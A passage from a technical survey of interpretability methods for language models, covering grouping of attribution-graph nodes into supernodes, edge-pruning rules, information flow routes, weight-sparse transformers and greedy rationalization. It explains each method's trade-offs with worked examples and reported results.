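The Louvain algorithm for community detection visits nodes in a random order, so two runs can give different groups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ran it ten times on a graph of 133 attention heads in GPT-2. Nine runs found five groups and the other found six. Agreement with the first run, measured by the adjusted Rand index, averaged 0.84 and was as low as 0.67. The index is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. A token graph might be more or less stable, but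 anyone who shows a reader one partition should check that another run gives similar groups.

The number of groups also depends partly on human choices, because these algorithms usually have a resolution setting that makes groups larger or smaller. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which groups a model's neurons, reports that no single resolution suits every mechanism. It therefore runs the algorithm at many resolutions, pools all the groups and tests each one on new data. Groups from different runs can overlap, so a node no longer has to belong to only one group. But the pool is larger than any single partition, so someone still has to choose which groups to show.

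### Grouping by role

The methods so far group causes with their effects and discard the edges between groups. Another option is to group nodes that play the same role and add up the edges between groups. In the 4-by-4 example, merging the inputs into {a, b} and {c, d} and the outputs into {p, q} and {r, s} reduces sixteen edges to four, with weights of 3.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8. The total weight is still 6.6, but the detail inside each merged edge is lost, such as whether a or b mattered more to p.

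Researchers who work with feature graphs put features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In a standard example, a model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features that respond to Dallas become one supernode, those that represent Texas another, and those that push the model towards writing "Austin" a third. The graph then shows a chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

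Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced the manual work with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five new prompts about the same concepts, and the rules classify each feature by where it activates in them. The rules labelled one feature as promoting the word "capital" because in other prompts it peaked on the word just before "capital", either "the" or "as". The Dallas prompt alone, where the feature peaked on "is", would suggest that it detects the word "is".

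The Dallas graph has 1,182 features even after weak ones are removed. The rules placed 458 of them in eight supernodes, while human annotators had placed 21 in five. Birardi and Paulo measured the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that runs through grouped features. It was 0.53 for the automatic groups and 0.30 for the human ones. The automatic groups therefore cover less than twice as much influence with about 22 times as many features, which suggests that a few well-chosen features account for much of it.

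To test whether the groups correspond to something in the model, they tried to change its answer. In prompts about other states, they suppressed the features in that state's supernodes, amplified those in the Texas supernodes and checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with human annotation of the Texas features. It never worked with the same number of random features from the same layers. Choosing the features with the most influence on the output, regardless of group, worked for at most 6 states. Similar swaps in four subject areas had the following success rates.

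| Subject | Swaps | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

A swap counts as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes works, so these are best-case figures. Still, the gap between the groups and the most influential features is the strongest result in favour of grouping. A reader can't tell from influence alone which features represent the state and which do something else. The test shows that the labels fit what the features do, at least for facts of this kind, but not that the groups account for the whole answer. The low rate for painters suggests that the rules work better for some subjects than for others.

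*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups a model's neurons by similarity instead of by rules. It gives each neuron two lists of numbers. One records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Two neurons count as similar only if both lists match. Spectral clustering then places similar neurons near each other and divides them into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

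Since nobody had defined a good supernode, the paper proposed three criteria. Members of a supernode should play similar roles, no single group should contain most of the neurons, and neurons with opposite effects on the output should be kept apart. Opposite effects cancel when added, so a merged edge could look weak even though both of its parts are strong. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a common clustering method. The groups were also much closer in size than those from k-means. But the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how clearly groups are separated, was only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The boundaries between these supernodes are blurred, so readers should not take them for natural divisions in the model.

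Some of the groups matter to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off one at a time. Grouping alone did not make the graph small enough, so when drawing the 64 groups, Arora and colleagues kept only the 50 strongest edges between them and left out any group without an edge.

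The simplest method leaves the grouping to a language model. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from texts that activate it and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. The model starts with the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, then merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. A graph of about 80 features costs three to six cents, and one of about 585 costs 61 cents.

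In a test on 100 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas example, the method found a supernode for that step in 97 cases. In two of the others it missed features for the step that were present, and in the third the reduced graph contained none. Suppressing the supernodes it found lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it, so they affected the answer as well as having plausible names.

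Patel and colleagues also compared the automatic groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. Given the description of a group, or supernode, another language model had to identify which text samples belonged to it. It was right 83.2% of the time for the automatic groups, 81.8% for the human ones and 54.7% for random ones. This test measures how well a description fits its group, but not whether the group belongs in an explanation of the output.

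The method groups features only by their meaning, ignoring their layer, their position in the prompt and the edges between them. Two features with similar descriptions can therefore share a supernode even if they influence the answer along different paths. On arithmetic questions, the method's labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. The method also depends on earlier pruning. For the 100 questions, the researchers reduced each graph to its 40 to 80 most influential nodes before giving it to the language model.

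## The case for keeping only the strongest edges

The weights in a dependency graph already rank its edges, so the simplest way to shrink the graph is to delete the weak edges and keep whatever still connects to the output. Pruning doesn't require guessing the number of groups or searching through partitions. A program compares each weight with a cut-off, which is quick even for millions of edges. Some grouping methods, including Patel and colleagues' method, rely on pruning anyway.

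Pruning can also keep chains of influence that a partition breaks. Suppose "What" influences "don't", and "don't" influences "know". A partition that puts "What" and "know" in different groups must cut at least one of the two edges, so the reader can't follow the path. A pruned graph shows the whole path if both edges are strong enough to keep.

The hard part is deciding which edges count as weak.

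### Four pruning rules

Take an output token with six incoming edges, whose weights are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Four common rules give four different answers:

- A relative threshold of 0.85 keeps every edge that is at least 85% as strong as the strongest one. The cut-off is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, so one edge survives.
- An absolute threshold of 0.2 keeps two edges.
- A top-three rule keeps three edges.
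- A cumulative rule of 85% adds edges, strongest first, until they hold 85% of the weight. The first three hold 0.80, so the rule needs the fourth, which brings the total to 0.90.

A token might have 100 incoming edges of 0.01 each, for example when a word sums up the mood of a long passage.

| Rule | Six unequal edges: kept | Weight kept | 100 equal edges: kept | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
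| Relative, 0.85 of the strongest | 1 | 40% | 100 | 100% |
| Absolute, 0.2 | 2 | 65% | 0 | 0% |
| Top three | 3 | 80% | 3 | 3% |
| Cumulative, 85% | 4 | 90% | 85 | 85% |

The relative threshold keeps the fewest edges for the first token and the most for the second. The absolute threshold leaves the second token with no explanation. The top-three rule gives it a misleading one, because the three edges it keeps are no stronger than the 97 it drops. The cumulative rule also drops 15 of the second token's edges arbitrarily. Some programs avoid this by keeping every edge that ties with the last one admitted, which here means keeping all 100.

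A threshold of 0.85 can therefore mean very different things in two papers. A relative threshold of 0.85 keeps 40% of the first token's weight, while a cumulative one keeps 90%.

The rules also differ in how tightly they limit the graph's size. For an answer of 500 tokens, the top-three rule gives at most 1,500 edges. If the weights arriving at each token sum to 1, an absolute threshold of 0.2 allows up to five edges per token, or 2,500 in total. The relative and cumulative rules have no such limit, since the number of edges they keep depends on how widely the influence spreads. Even 1,500 edges is far more than the 200 a reader might manage in a static diagram.

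### Keeping only what reaches the target

Most of those edges explain tokens the reader didn't ask about, such as commas and articles. Pruning systems therefore usually start from one target token and keep only the nodes that still have a path to it.

Suppose the target has two incoming edges, 0.30 from token u and 0.19 from token v. Token u has an edge of 0.50 from token r, and token v has an edge of 0.90 from token s. An absolute threshold of 0.2 deletes the edge from v to the target. The edge from s to v passes the threshold, but it no longer connects to the target, so the program discards it too. The reader sees only the path from r through u to the target.

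This step makes the graph much smaller, but it can discard a stronger path than the one it keeps. In the example, the discarded path from s carries 0.90 × 0.19 = 0.171, while the surviving path carries only 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. Dropping a single edge just below the threshold can cut off everything behind it, yet a chain of four edges of 0.25 each survives although it carries only 0.4% of the influence. Weak edges can also add up to a large influence over many paths, so some researchers want to count the paths before selecting.

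A program can prune the whole graph and then check which nodes still reach the target, or it can start at the target and work backward, adding only the edges that pass the rule. Both approaches give the same result if the rule depends only on each node's incoming edges. Working backward saves computation because the program never tests the edges into nodes it doesn't reach.

### Information flow routes

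The backward approach comes from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*. Their graph has nodes for each token position at each layer of the model. An edge stands for a vector that one part of the model adds to another, so the vector at each node is the sum of the vectors that arrive there. The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector zⱼ is to the sum y:

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0),

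where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total for all incoming edges gives importances that sum to 1.

In an invented example, the vectors (3, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −1) arrive at a node and add up to (4, 2). The size of the sum is 6. The distances of the three vectors from it are 1, 3 and 8, so their proximities are 5, 3 and 0, and their importances are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The third vector changed the sum, but its importance is 0 because it points the other way. The method always prunes such an edge, even when the reader wants to know what counted against an answer.

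The algorithm starts at the top layer of the position where the model makes its prediction. It keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats until it has no nodes left to visit. Ferrando and Voita set τ to 0.04 for a diagram of GPT-2 continuing the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Since the importances of a node's incoming edges sum to 1, no node can keep more than 24 of them at that setting, however long the text is. But in a long text where attention is diffuse, the edges from other tokens may all fall below the threshold, and the trace can then follow a single position down through the layers without reaching the words that influenced the prediction.

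The result also depends on how finely the method divides the model. It scores the connections of each attention head separately but scores a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each position on its own) as a whole. Feed-forward blocks therefore tend to score higher, and Ferrando and Voita suggest that they could have their own threshold. In their experiments, they removed weak connections within each head before adding up the heads. If five heads each connect the same two tokens with importance 0.03, a threshold of 0.04 removes all five connections, even though their total importance is 0.15. Ferrando and Voita say the order of these steps made no significant difference in practice.

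Speed is a strong argument for the method. Circuit researchers often use patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state with its value from a run on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Every replacement requires another run. On a batch of 50 sentences like the one about Mary and John, an automated patching method took 8 minutes to find the important components, while Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds. Patching also requires someone to write pairs of contrasting prompts, whereas information flow routes can explain any prediction without them. This let Ferrando and Voita study general patterns in Llama 2 on 1,000 ordinary sentences.

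Ferrando and Voita checked the method against two tasks for which earlier researchers had found the important attention heads. In both, the routes included those heads and many others. For the sentences about Mary and John, some of the extra heads appeared in nearly every graph. When Ferrando and Voita compared these routes with the routes for sentences containing three different names, the extra heads dropped out because they mattered for both kinds of sentence. The comparison also showed that heads attending to the previous token, which the earlier researchers had counted as important, matter for both kinds and are not specific to the task.

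*The Same But Different* (2024) used both information flow routes and a form of patching to compare how models handle different languages. It reports the same trade-off, in that the routes need no matched pairs of prompts but tend to contain more generic components and give larger circuits. A strong edge matters to the computation, but it may matter equally to almost every prediction the model makes, so ranking by weight alone can fill a small graph with edges that explain little about the particular answer.

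The choice of contrast can also mislead, because it affects which components look specific to the task. In the second task, the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Researchers who used patching had chosen a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita point out that the model must still pick a later year with this contrast, and they found that the same heads remained important. The heads that compare numbers became less important when the contrast was a year ending in 00.

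### Feature graphs and longer texts

Anthropic's circuit tracing (2025) prunes feature graphs with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. Deleting a node also removes every edge attached to it, so keeping a random half of the nodes in a densely connected graph leaves only about a quarter of the edges. Deleting only edges can leave most of the nodes in place.

Pruning alone often leaves these graphs too large to read. The pruned Dallas graph still had more than 1,000 features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier method that needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. It also notes that circuit tracing doesn't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does. A connection can therefore survive pruning and still be unexplained.

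Long texts pose a separate problem, because a program must compute edges before it can compare them. Stream (Rosser et al., 2025) prunes attention links over long contexts. Tan and colleagues instead prune while they build the graph. To find the edges into a node, they pass relevance back from it to the layer below, which normally takes one backward pass per node. They skip nodes with relevance below 0.01 and process several of the remaining nodes in a single pass.

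For a text of 252 tokens, processing 16 nodes together cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. The gain was smaller for 1,508 tokens, where processing eight nodes together cut the time from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds and processing 16 took longer than processing eight. Early pruning matters most for long texts, but it prevents readers from recovering omitted edges by lowering the threshold later, because the program never computed them.

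### Pruned graphs of real failures

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether pruned graphs help people understand mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. They ask why the model preferred a wrong token to one that would have led to a correct answer, and trace the difference between the two tokens' logits. If a word in the prompt raises both logits by 3, it contributes nothing to the difference and drops out of the explanation. This removes some of the generic influence that a ranking by strength would keep.

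They combine several of the rules described above. They first skip nodes with relevance below 0.01. They then apply a cumulative rule between each pair of layers, keeping the strongest edges, including ties, until these hold 85% of the absolute weight. Finally, they discard everything that has no path to the last position in the top layer.

The cumulative rule adapts to large differences in scale between layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model studied, the average relevance at the predicting position grew from 0.66 at the input to 18.85 at the top layer. A fixed threshold of 0.01 is 1.5% of the input average but only 0.05% of the top-layer average, so a fixed threshold for edges as well would have been much stricter in the lower layers.

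Most failures never reached the graph stage. To qualify, a failure needed an identifiable first wrong token and a replacement that put the model back on a correct course. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the replacement's by more than 1.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failures | Share that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with simulated apps | 300 | 17.0% |
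| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Together these percentages give about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. On three of the benchmarks, the most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable replacement token, which ruled out 68% of the failures on GAIA2. On EvalPlus, the more common obstacle was being unable to identify the first wrong token. Failures that build up over many steps are thus underrepresented, and a graph of a long text would be most useful for these.

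For each qualifying failure, Tan and colleagues first looked at a heatmap of scores for the input tokens, and built a graph only when the heatmap didn't explain the error. The heatmap was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. In an appendix, they analyse 57 failures from the three benchmarks with short prompts, of which the heatmap explained 34, or 60%. They describe these 57 as all the qualifying failures from those benchmarks, although the percentages in the table imply about 145.

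That left 23 failures for the graphs, which explained some of them. On MATH, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained by either method. In one of these, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then chose the wrong next digit. Tan and colleagues think explaining this error would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, which their graph combines into a single node per position and layer.

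After discussing the definitions, two people labelled whether the heatmap, the graph or neither explained each of 34 EvalPlus failures. They went on to classify the error pattern in 24, a step reserved for explained cases, which suggests that neither method explained about 10 of the 34, or 29%. The two labellers agreed in 88% of these cases. Before the discussion, they had agreed on only 47% of an earlier EvalPlus batch and 50% of the MATH cases, so whether a graph explains an error depends partly on the person reading it.

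A graph can help explain an error that a heatmap doesn't. In one case, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two names for a tonic in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of an opening bracket. In the heatmap, the words about brackets already counted strongly against "First", so it wasn't clear why the model still wrote it. In the graph, the influence of the bracket token jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16 and briefly overtook that of "First". Then "First" gained more in layers 18, 20 and 23 than the bracket did in layers 22 and 24. This shows where the balance changed, though not why those layers favoured "First".

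Tan and colleagues used thresholds to prune this graph to a size a person could edit. To make it readable, they then had to choose more layers and weak edges to leave out by hand.

In one MATH example, most of the influence came from the start-of-text marker and bypassed most of the reasoning written before the error. Tan and colleagues concluded that the error came from a bias inside the model, not from misreading the steps. But that marker is a common attention sink, so its strong edges are weak evidence about this error.

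They also split the relevance at the predicting position into a part from the starting marker, a part from other tokens, and a remainder. In the early layers, the remainder made up about 73% of the total excluding the starting marker, which they interpret as bias at that position. But if they calculated the remainder from the pruned graph, it also includes the relevance of every deleted edge, and pruning would account for part of the apparent bias.

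Keeping only the strongest edges hides the cause of the most common type of error. On all four benchmarks, the model most often failed by giving too little weight to a relevant word. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma in a travel plan after the prompt had forbidden commas. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, as it did in a larger model, but it didn't. A heatmap shows the word with almost no colour, whereas a pruned graph deletes its weak edge, so the reader can't see the word that explains the error.

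Strong scores were still useful in another test. On 60 failures from all four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. With gradient-based scores, it took 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. So a few strong tokens often sustain an error, but success in this test did not require the model to produce the right token.

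### How much the threshold matters

Papers seldom report what happens when the pruning threshold changes, but *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) does. It traces statements in a conversation back to earlier turns, using whole turns as nodes. The method keeps an edge if the edge's score is at least α times that of the strongest edge into the same node, with α set to 0.85. This rule would work the same way for tokens.

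They chose a relative threshold because attention scores, usually between 0.01 and 0.15, vary with the attribution method and the part of the graph. An absolute threshold of 0.1 might keep every edge at one node and none at another. With α = 1, only the strongest edge into each node remains, and the graph becomes a single chain unless there are ties.

To test the setting, Tang and colleagues used 190 statements from 30 conversations with an assistant that could call software tools. They compared each pruned graph with a reference graph that language models had annotated. Their measure, edge F1, combines precision (the share of the pruned graph's edges that are in the reference graph) with recall (the share of the reference graph's edges that are in the pruned graph). A score of 1 means the two graphs match exactly.

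With attention averaged over all heads, the score peaked at 0.736 with α = 0.85. With the learned head weights of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, it peaked at 0.747 with α = 0.70 and was 0.021 lower at 0.85. For both methods, the score varied by less than 0.025 between α = 0.65 and α = 0.90, so a user of this system doesn't have to find an exact threshold.

Leaving out the threshold had a much larger effect. When Tang and colleagues kept the k strongest edges into each node, the score for averaged attention fell from 0.729 with one edge to 0.490 with three. This may be because extra edges lower precision. If a turn has one true source and the graph shows three, including the true one, recall is 1 but precision is 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. With the threshold in place, allowing two edges raised the score from 0.729 to 0.736, and allowing a third made almost no difference.

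The best result with branches was thus only 0.007 higher than the result from always keeping the single strongest edge. In this test, the threshold mainly kept extra edges out of the graph and did little to find additional sources. There may have been few to find, because only 30% of the statements in the full collection of conversations from which Tang and colleagues drew the test have two or more sources. In their other collection, 73% do, but they didn't test the threshold there. The flat results between 0.65 and 0.90 therefore don't show that the setting is safe for texts where each statement combines many sources. The reference graphs also record which turns contain the needed information, and the model may have used different ones.

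### Training models with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues propose changing the model so that there is less to prune. After each step of training a transformer, they keep only the largest weights (the numbers that connect one part of the network to another) in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. In effect, they apply a strongest-edges rule during training, so the model learns to work with the remaining connections.

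Unlike in a token graph, a node in their graphs is a single neuron or channel inside the model, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuits they find describe how the model performs one kind of task, not which words influenced a particular text.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes the model needed to perform well, with every other node fixed at its average value. At the same level of task performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

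One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to show in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the matching closing mark. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses.

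Other circuits are less self-contained. The one that counts nested brackets has components with 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt anyone could have traced it without examples of the task. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, partly because their pruning left in nodes with almost no effect.

Still, the bracket circuit led to a correct prediction of a new error, which is better evidence of understanding than a graph's plausibility. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When Gao and colleagues gave the model long nested lists, it closed them with too few brackets, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

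Setting more of a model's weights to zero worsens its predictions if the total number of weights stays the same. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Draye and colleagues made only the attention sparse and started from trained models, and their models lost much less accuracy.

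Gao and colleagues don't expect models trained this way to ever match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with connections at each layer that translate between the two. In a small test with four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when to end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect.

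## The case for the smallest context that gives the same output

A reader can't tell from the weights in a pruned graph whether the model would still write the same word if it saw only the remaining tokens. The search for the smallest sufficient context tests this by running the model on subsets of the context instead of ranking edges. A subset counts as an explanation only if the prediction stays the same.

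*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with GPT-2. After "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the", the next word is "constitutionality". GPT-2 still predicts it from "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", without words such as "on Tuesday", so these four words are a sufficient rationale.

Ranking tokens by score can miss the smallest set that gives the same output, because a token's usefulness depends on which other tokens are present. Two words with moderate scores may together be enough to produce a prediction, while a word with a high score may add nothing once another word is present.

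### The objective

For the token xₜ that the model wrote at position t, Vafa and colleagues look for the subset S of the earlier tokens that solves

minimize |S| subject to argmax_v P(v | x_S) = xₜ.

Here |S| is the number of tokens in the subset, x_S is the text made of those tokens, and v runs over the vocabulary. The condition makes the rationale sufficient, and minimizing |S| makes it short. Several subsets may tie for the smallest, and any of them satisfies the objective.

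The condition requires only that xₜ stay the most likely token, so its probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.3 as long as every other token's probability is below 0.3. By DeYoung and colleagues' measure of sufficiency, that fall of 0.6 would be a large loss.

Earlier methods for text classifiers usually trained a second network to choose the words in the rationale, with a penalty for each word chosen. The penalty sometimes made the network choose no words. The condition above rules this out unless the model predicts the same token without any context. Those methods also don't transfer well to language models, because a language model makes a prediction for every token, each with its own rationale, while a classifier makes only one per text.

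Brute-force search for the smallest subset is impractical for all but short texts. A context of 50 tokens has about 10¹⁵ subsets, 15.9 million of which contain exactly six tokens. Vafa and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as finding SOCRAT's partition. To see why, suppose a model predicts a word only when its context supplies ten particular facts, and each token supplies some of them. The smallest rationale is then the smallest set of tokens that together supply all ten facts. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

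### Greedy rationalization

Vafa and colleagues therefore build the rationale one token at a time. Their algorithm, greedy rationalization, works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rationale. (In practice, it starts with the token just before the prediction, because a transformer computes its next word at that position.)
2. Add each remaining token to the rationale in turn, and run the model on each result.
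3. Keep the token that gives the original output the highest probability.
4. Stop if the original output is now the model's top prediction. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In their illustration, the model has predicted "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". The algorithm tries four additions.

| Word added to "dogs" | Probability of "bark" |
|---|---|
| loud | 0.41 |
| hungry | 0.13 |
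| The | 0.04 |
| and | 0.03 |

The algorithm adds "loud". If no other word now has a probability above 0.41, the rationale is "loud dogs" and the search ends. If another word, such as "run", still has a higher probability, the algorithm tries to add a third token.

The search always ends, since at worst the rationale grows to include the full context. It needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients or attention weights. But it evaluates tokens one at a time, so when two tokens help only as a pair, neither looks useful and the algorithm may add several weaker ones first. It also never removes a token that later additions have made unnecessary. In set cover, there is a limit on how much larger the greedy answer can be than the smallest one, because a set never covers more new elements later than it would have earlier. Tokens in a language model's context can become more useful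 once others are present, so that guarantee doesn't carry over.

### When the search stops being cheap

Transformer attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a run on n tokens takes work proportional to n². For a context of t tokens, step n of greedy rationalization makes up to t runs on n tokens each, so its work is proportional to n²t. Adding up the steps for a rationale of m tokens gives about m³t/3, or O(m³t), while one run on the full context takes O(t²). The search therefore takes at most the same order of computation as one full run if m is no more than about the cube root of t, which is 10 tokens for a context of 1,000 and 23 for one of 12,374.

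Vafa and colleagues timed the search on GPT-2 Large, using prompts of a few sentences. It took 0.30 seconds on average, compared with 1.22 seconds for a version that processed the full input every time and hid the unwanted tokens. An exhaustive search took more than 60 seconds, even though they ran it only where the best rationale had six tokens or fewer.

However, the O(m³t) estimate is optimistic for long texts, because a transformer also does work that grows with n rather than n², and this is usually most of the work at ordinary lengths. To find a 20-token rationale, the algorithm runs the model on sets of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 tokens for nearly every candidate token. These sets add up to 210 tokens per candidate, so the search processes about 210 times as many tokens as one run on the full context. For the 12,374-token prompt, it needs about 247,000 short runs to explain one output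 token. A single full run scores all 500 tokens of the answer, but the search must start again for each of them.

### Texts with holes

A language model learns from complete texts, and "loud dogs" with gaps around it is not a complete text. Strictly, the probability of the third token given only the first is an average over everything the second could have been:

P(x₃ | x₁) = Σₖ P(x₃ | x₁, x₂ = k) P(x₂ = k | x₁).

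With ten tokens missing and a vocabulary of 50,000, this sum would have 50,000¹⁰ terms. Greedy rationalization instead gives the model the incomplete text and uses its prediction directly. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that this prediction is close to the average.

GPT-2 can make badly wrong predictions from incomplete text. If its only input is the word "the" at any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again. A rationale built from such predictions may reflect how the model reacts to incomplete text rather than how it produced the original.

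The remedy is to train the model on text with random words missing. Vafa and colleagues call the result compatibility, because the model's predictions from different subsets are then consistent with a single probability distribution. They first tested it on strings of 17 random zeros and ones, where a small model had to predict which digit was more common. The model was far too confident when given only a few of the digits after ordinary training, but its confidence was close to the correct value after training with missing digits.

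For GPT-2 Large, they had to choose carefully how to drop tokens during training. If each token in a 1,024-token text has a 50% chance of being dropped, 99% of the resulting contexts have between 464 and 560 tokens, and contexts as short as a rationale practically never occur. They therefore used the full context half the time, and the other half they picked a length at random and then a random subset of that length. The training took 15 hours on one graphics processor and did not make the model worse at predicting complete texts.

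The burden of fine-tuning is modest for GPT-2, but as with Draye and colleagues' retraining, the explanation then describes a different model from the one that wrote the text. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, so the method can't be used on a model available only through an API. Without fine-tuning, the rationales are longer, and in one experiment their average length rose from 7.1 to 13.1 tokens.

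### Shorter than rankings, and closer to people

That experiment used 175 short passages in which GPT-2 had to recall an earlier word. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a bad dream in an aside and then names the capital, "Tokyo". The rationale should contain "Japan" and nothing from the aside. A second experiment used 107 passages from stories, where the model had to predict the last word. For each passage, one person ranked the most informative words, and another person saw those words one at a time until guessing the last word. The words shown by then are the human rationale.

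Vafa and colleagues also turned attribution scores into rationales to compare searching with ranking. They added tokens in order of score, highest first, until the model made the original prediction.

| Method | Recall: tokens | Recall: free of the aside | Stories: tokens | Stories: F1 against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 43% | 17.9 | 0.35 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% | 48.7 | 0.28 |
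| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% | 54.6 | 0.25 |
| Gradient length | 22.5 | 6% | 60.2 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% | 62.8 | 0.21 |
| Gradient × input | 38.0 | 1% | 68.3 | 0.21 |

An exhaustive search found the true minimum for 40 of the recall passages. Greedy rationales were 1.2 times as long as the minimum on average, and those from the best ranking were 2.6 times as long.

Greedy rationalization optimizes for length, so we would expect its rationales to be short. Checking rationales for words from the aside is a fairer test of faithfulness, because the model made the same prediction with the aside removed. Greedy rationales did much better on this test too, but 57% still contained at least one word from the aside.

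The agreement with people is less impressive than it looks in the table. After the first five tokens, the attention ranking matched the human rationales better than greedy rationalization did. Its final F1 was lower because it then needed dozens more tokens to make the prediction. People also needed only 6.0 words on average, a third of what GPT-2 needed.

The results for translation were similar. Vafa and colleagues joined unrelated pairs of German sentences and their English translations, then counted how often the rationale for a word in one translation included words from the other pair. Greedy rationales contained 0.12 stray source words on average, compared with 0.40 for the best ranking. On 500 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words, greedy rationales had 4.9 source tokens and those built from rankings had at least 10.2. But the first source word chosen by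 attention was correct slightly more often than the first chosen by the greedy method (66% against 64%).

These experiments support searching rather than ranking when the aim is to find a sufficient set. For finding only the one or two most important words, ranking by attention did about as well and took much less computation.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated greedy rationalization on current large models, which are hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 Large. In the closest work, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to turn descriptions of programming tasks into logical formulas, following a worked example of 1,749 characters. The researchers looked for the smallest part of that example with which a model still produced the same formulas.

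To find a small context that gives the same output, researchers have used delta debugging, a method programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. It starts with the full text and removes pieces. It first splits the text in two and checks whether either half is enough to give the same output. If neither is, it splits the text into smaller pieces and checks whether it can drop any of them, and so on. At the end, removing any single remaining piece would change the output, although a quite different subset might be smaller still.

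On average, 65.3% of the characters were unnecessary. The models mostly needed labels, lists of constraints and logical expressions, while ordinary prose could be removed. The amount needed varied widely. With output randomness set to zero, Llama-3.3-70B needed about 220 characters and Mistral-Small-24B about 1,080. The two largest models needed the least, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model needed less than Mistral.

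The result suggests that small sufficient subsets also exist for larger models, even without compatibility training. But it comes from one worked example and two test questions, and from a task with a rigid format, where the prose may be unusually easy to drop. The researchers also tested the shortened examples on other models. Some models produced shortened examples that worked for other models too, and some could use the shortened examples of most others. A subset found on one model may therefore work for another, but not for every pair of models, so a researcher would have to check.

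### Fitting a sparse model to random deletions

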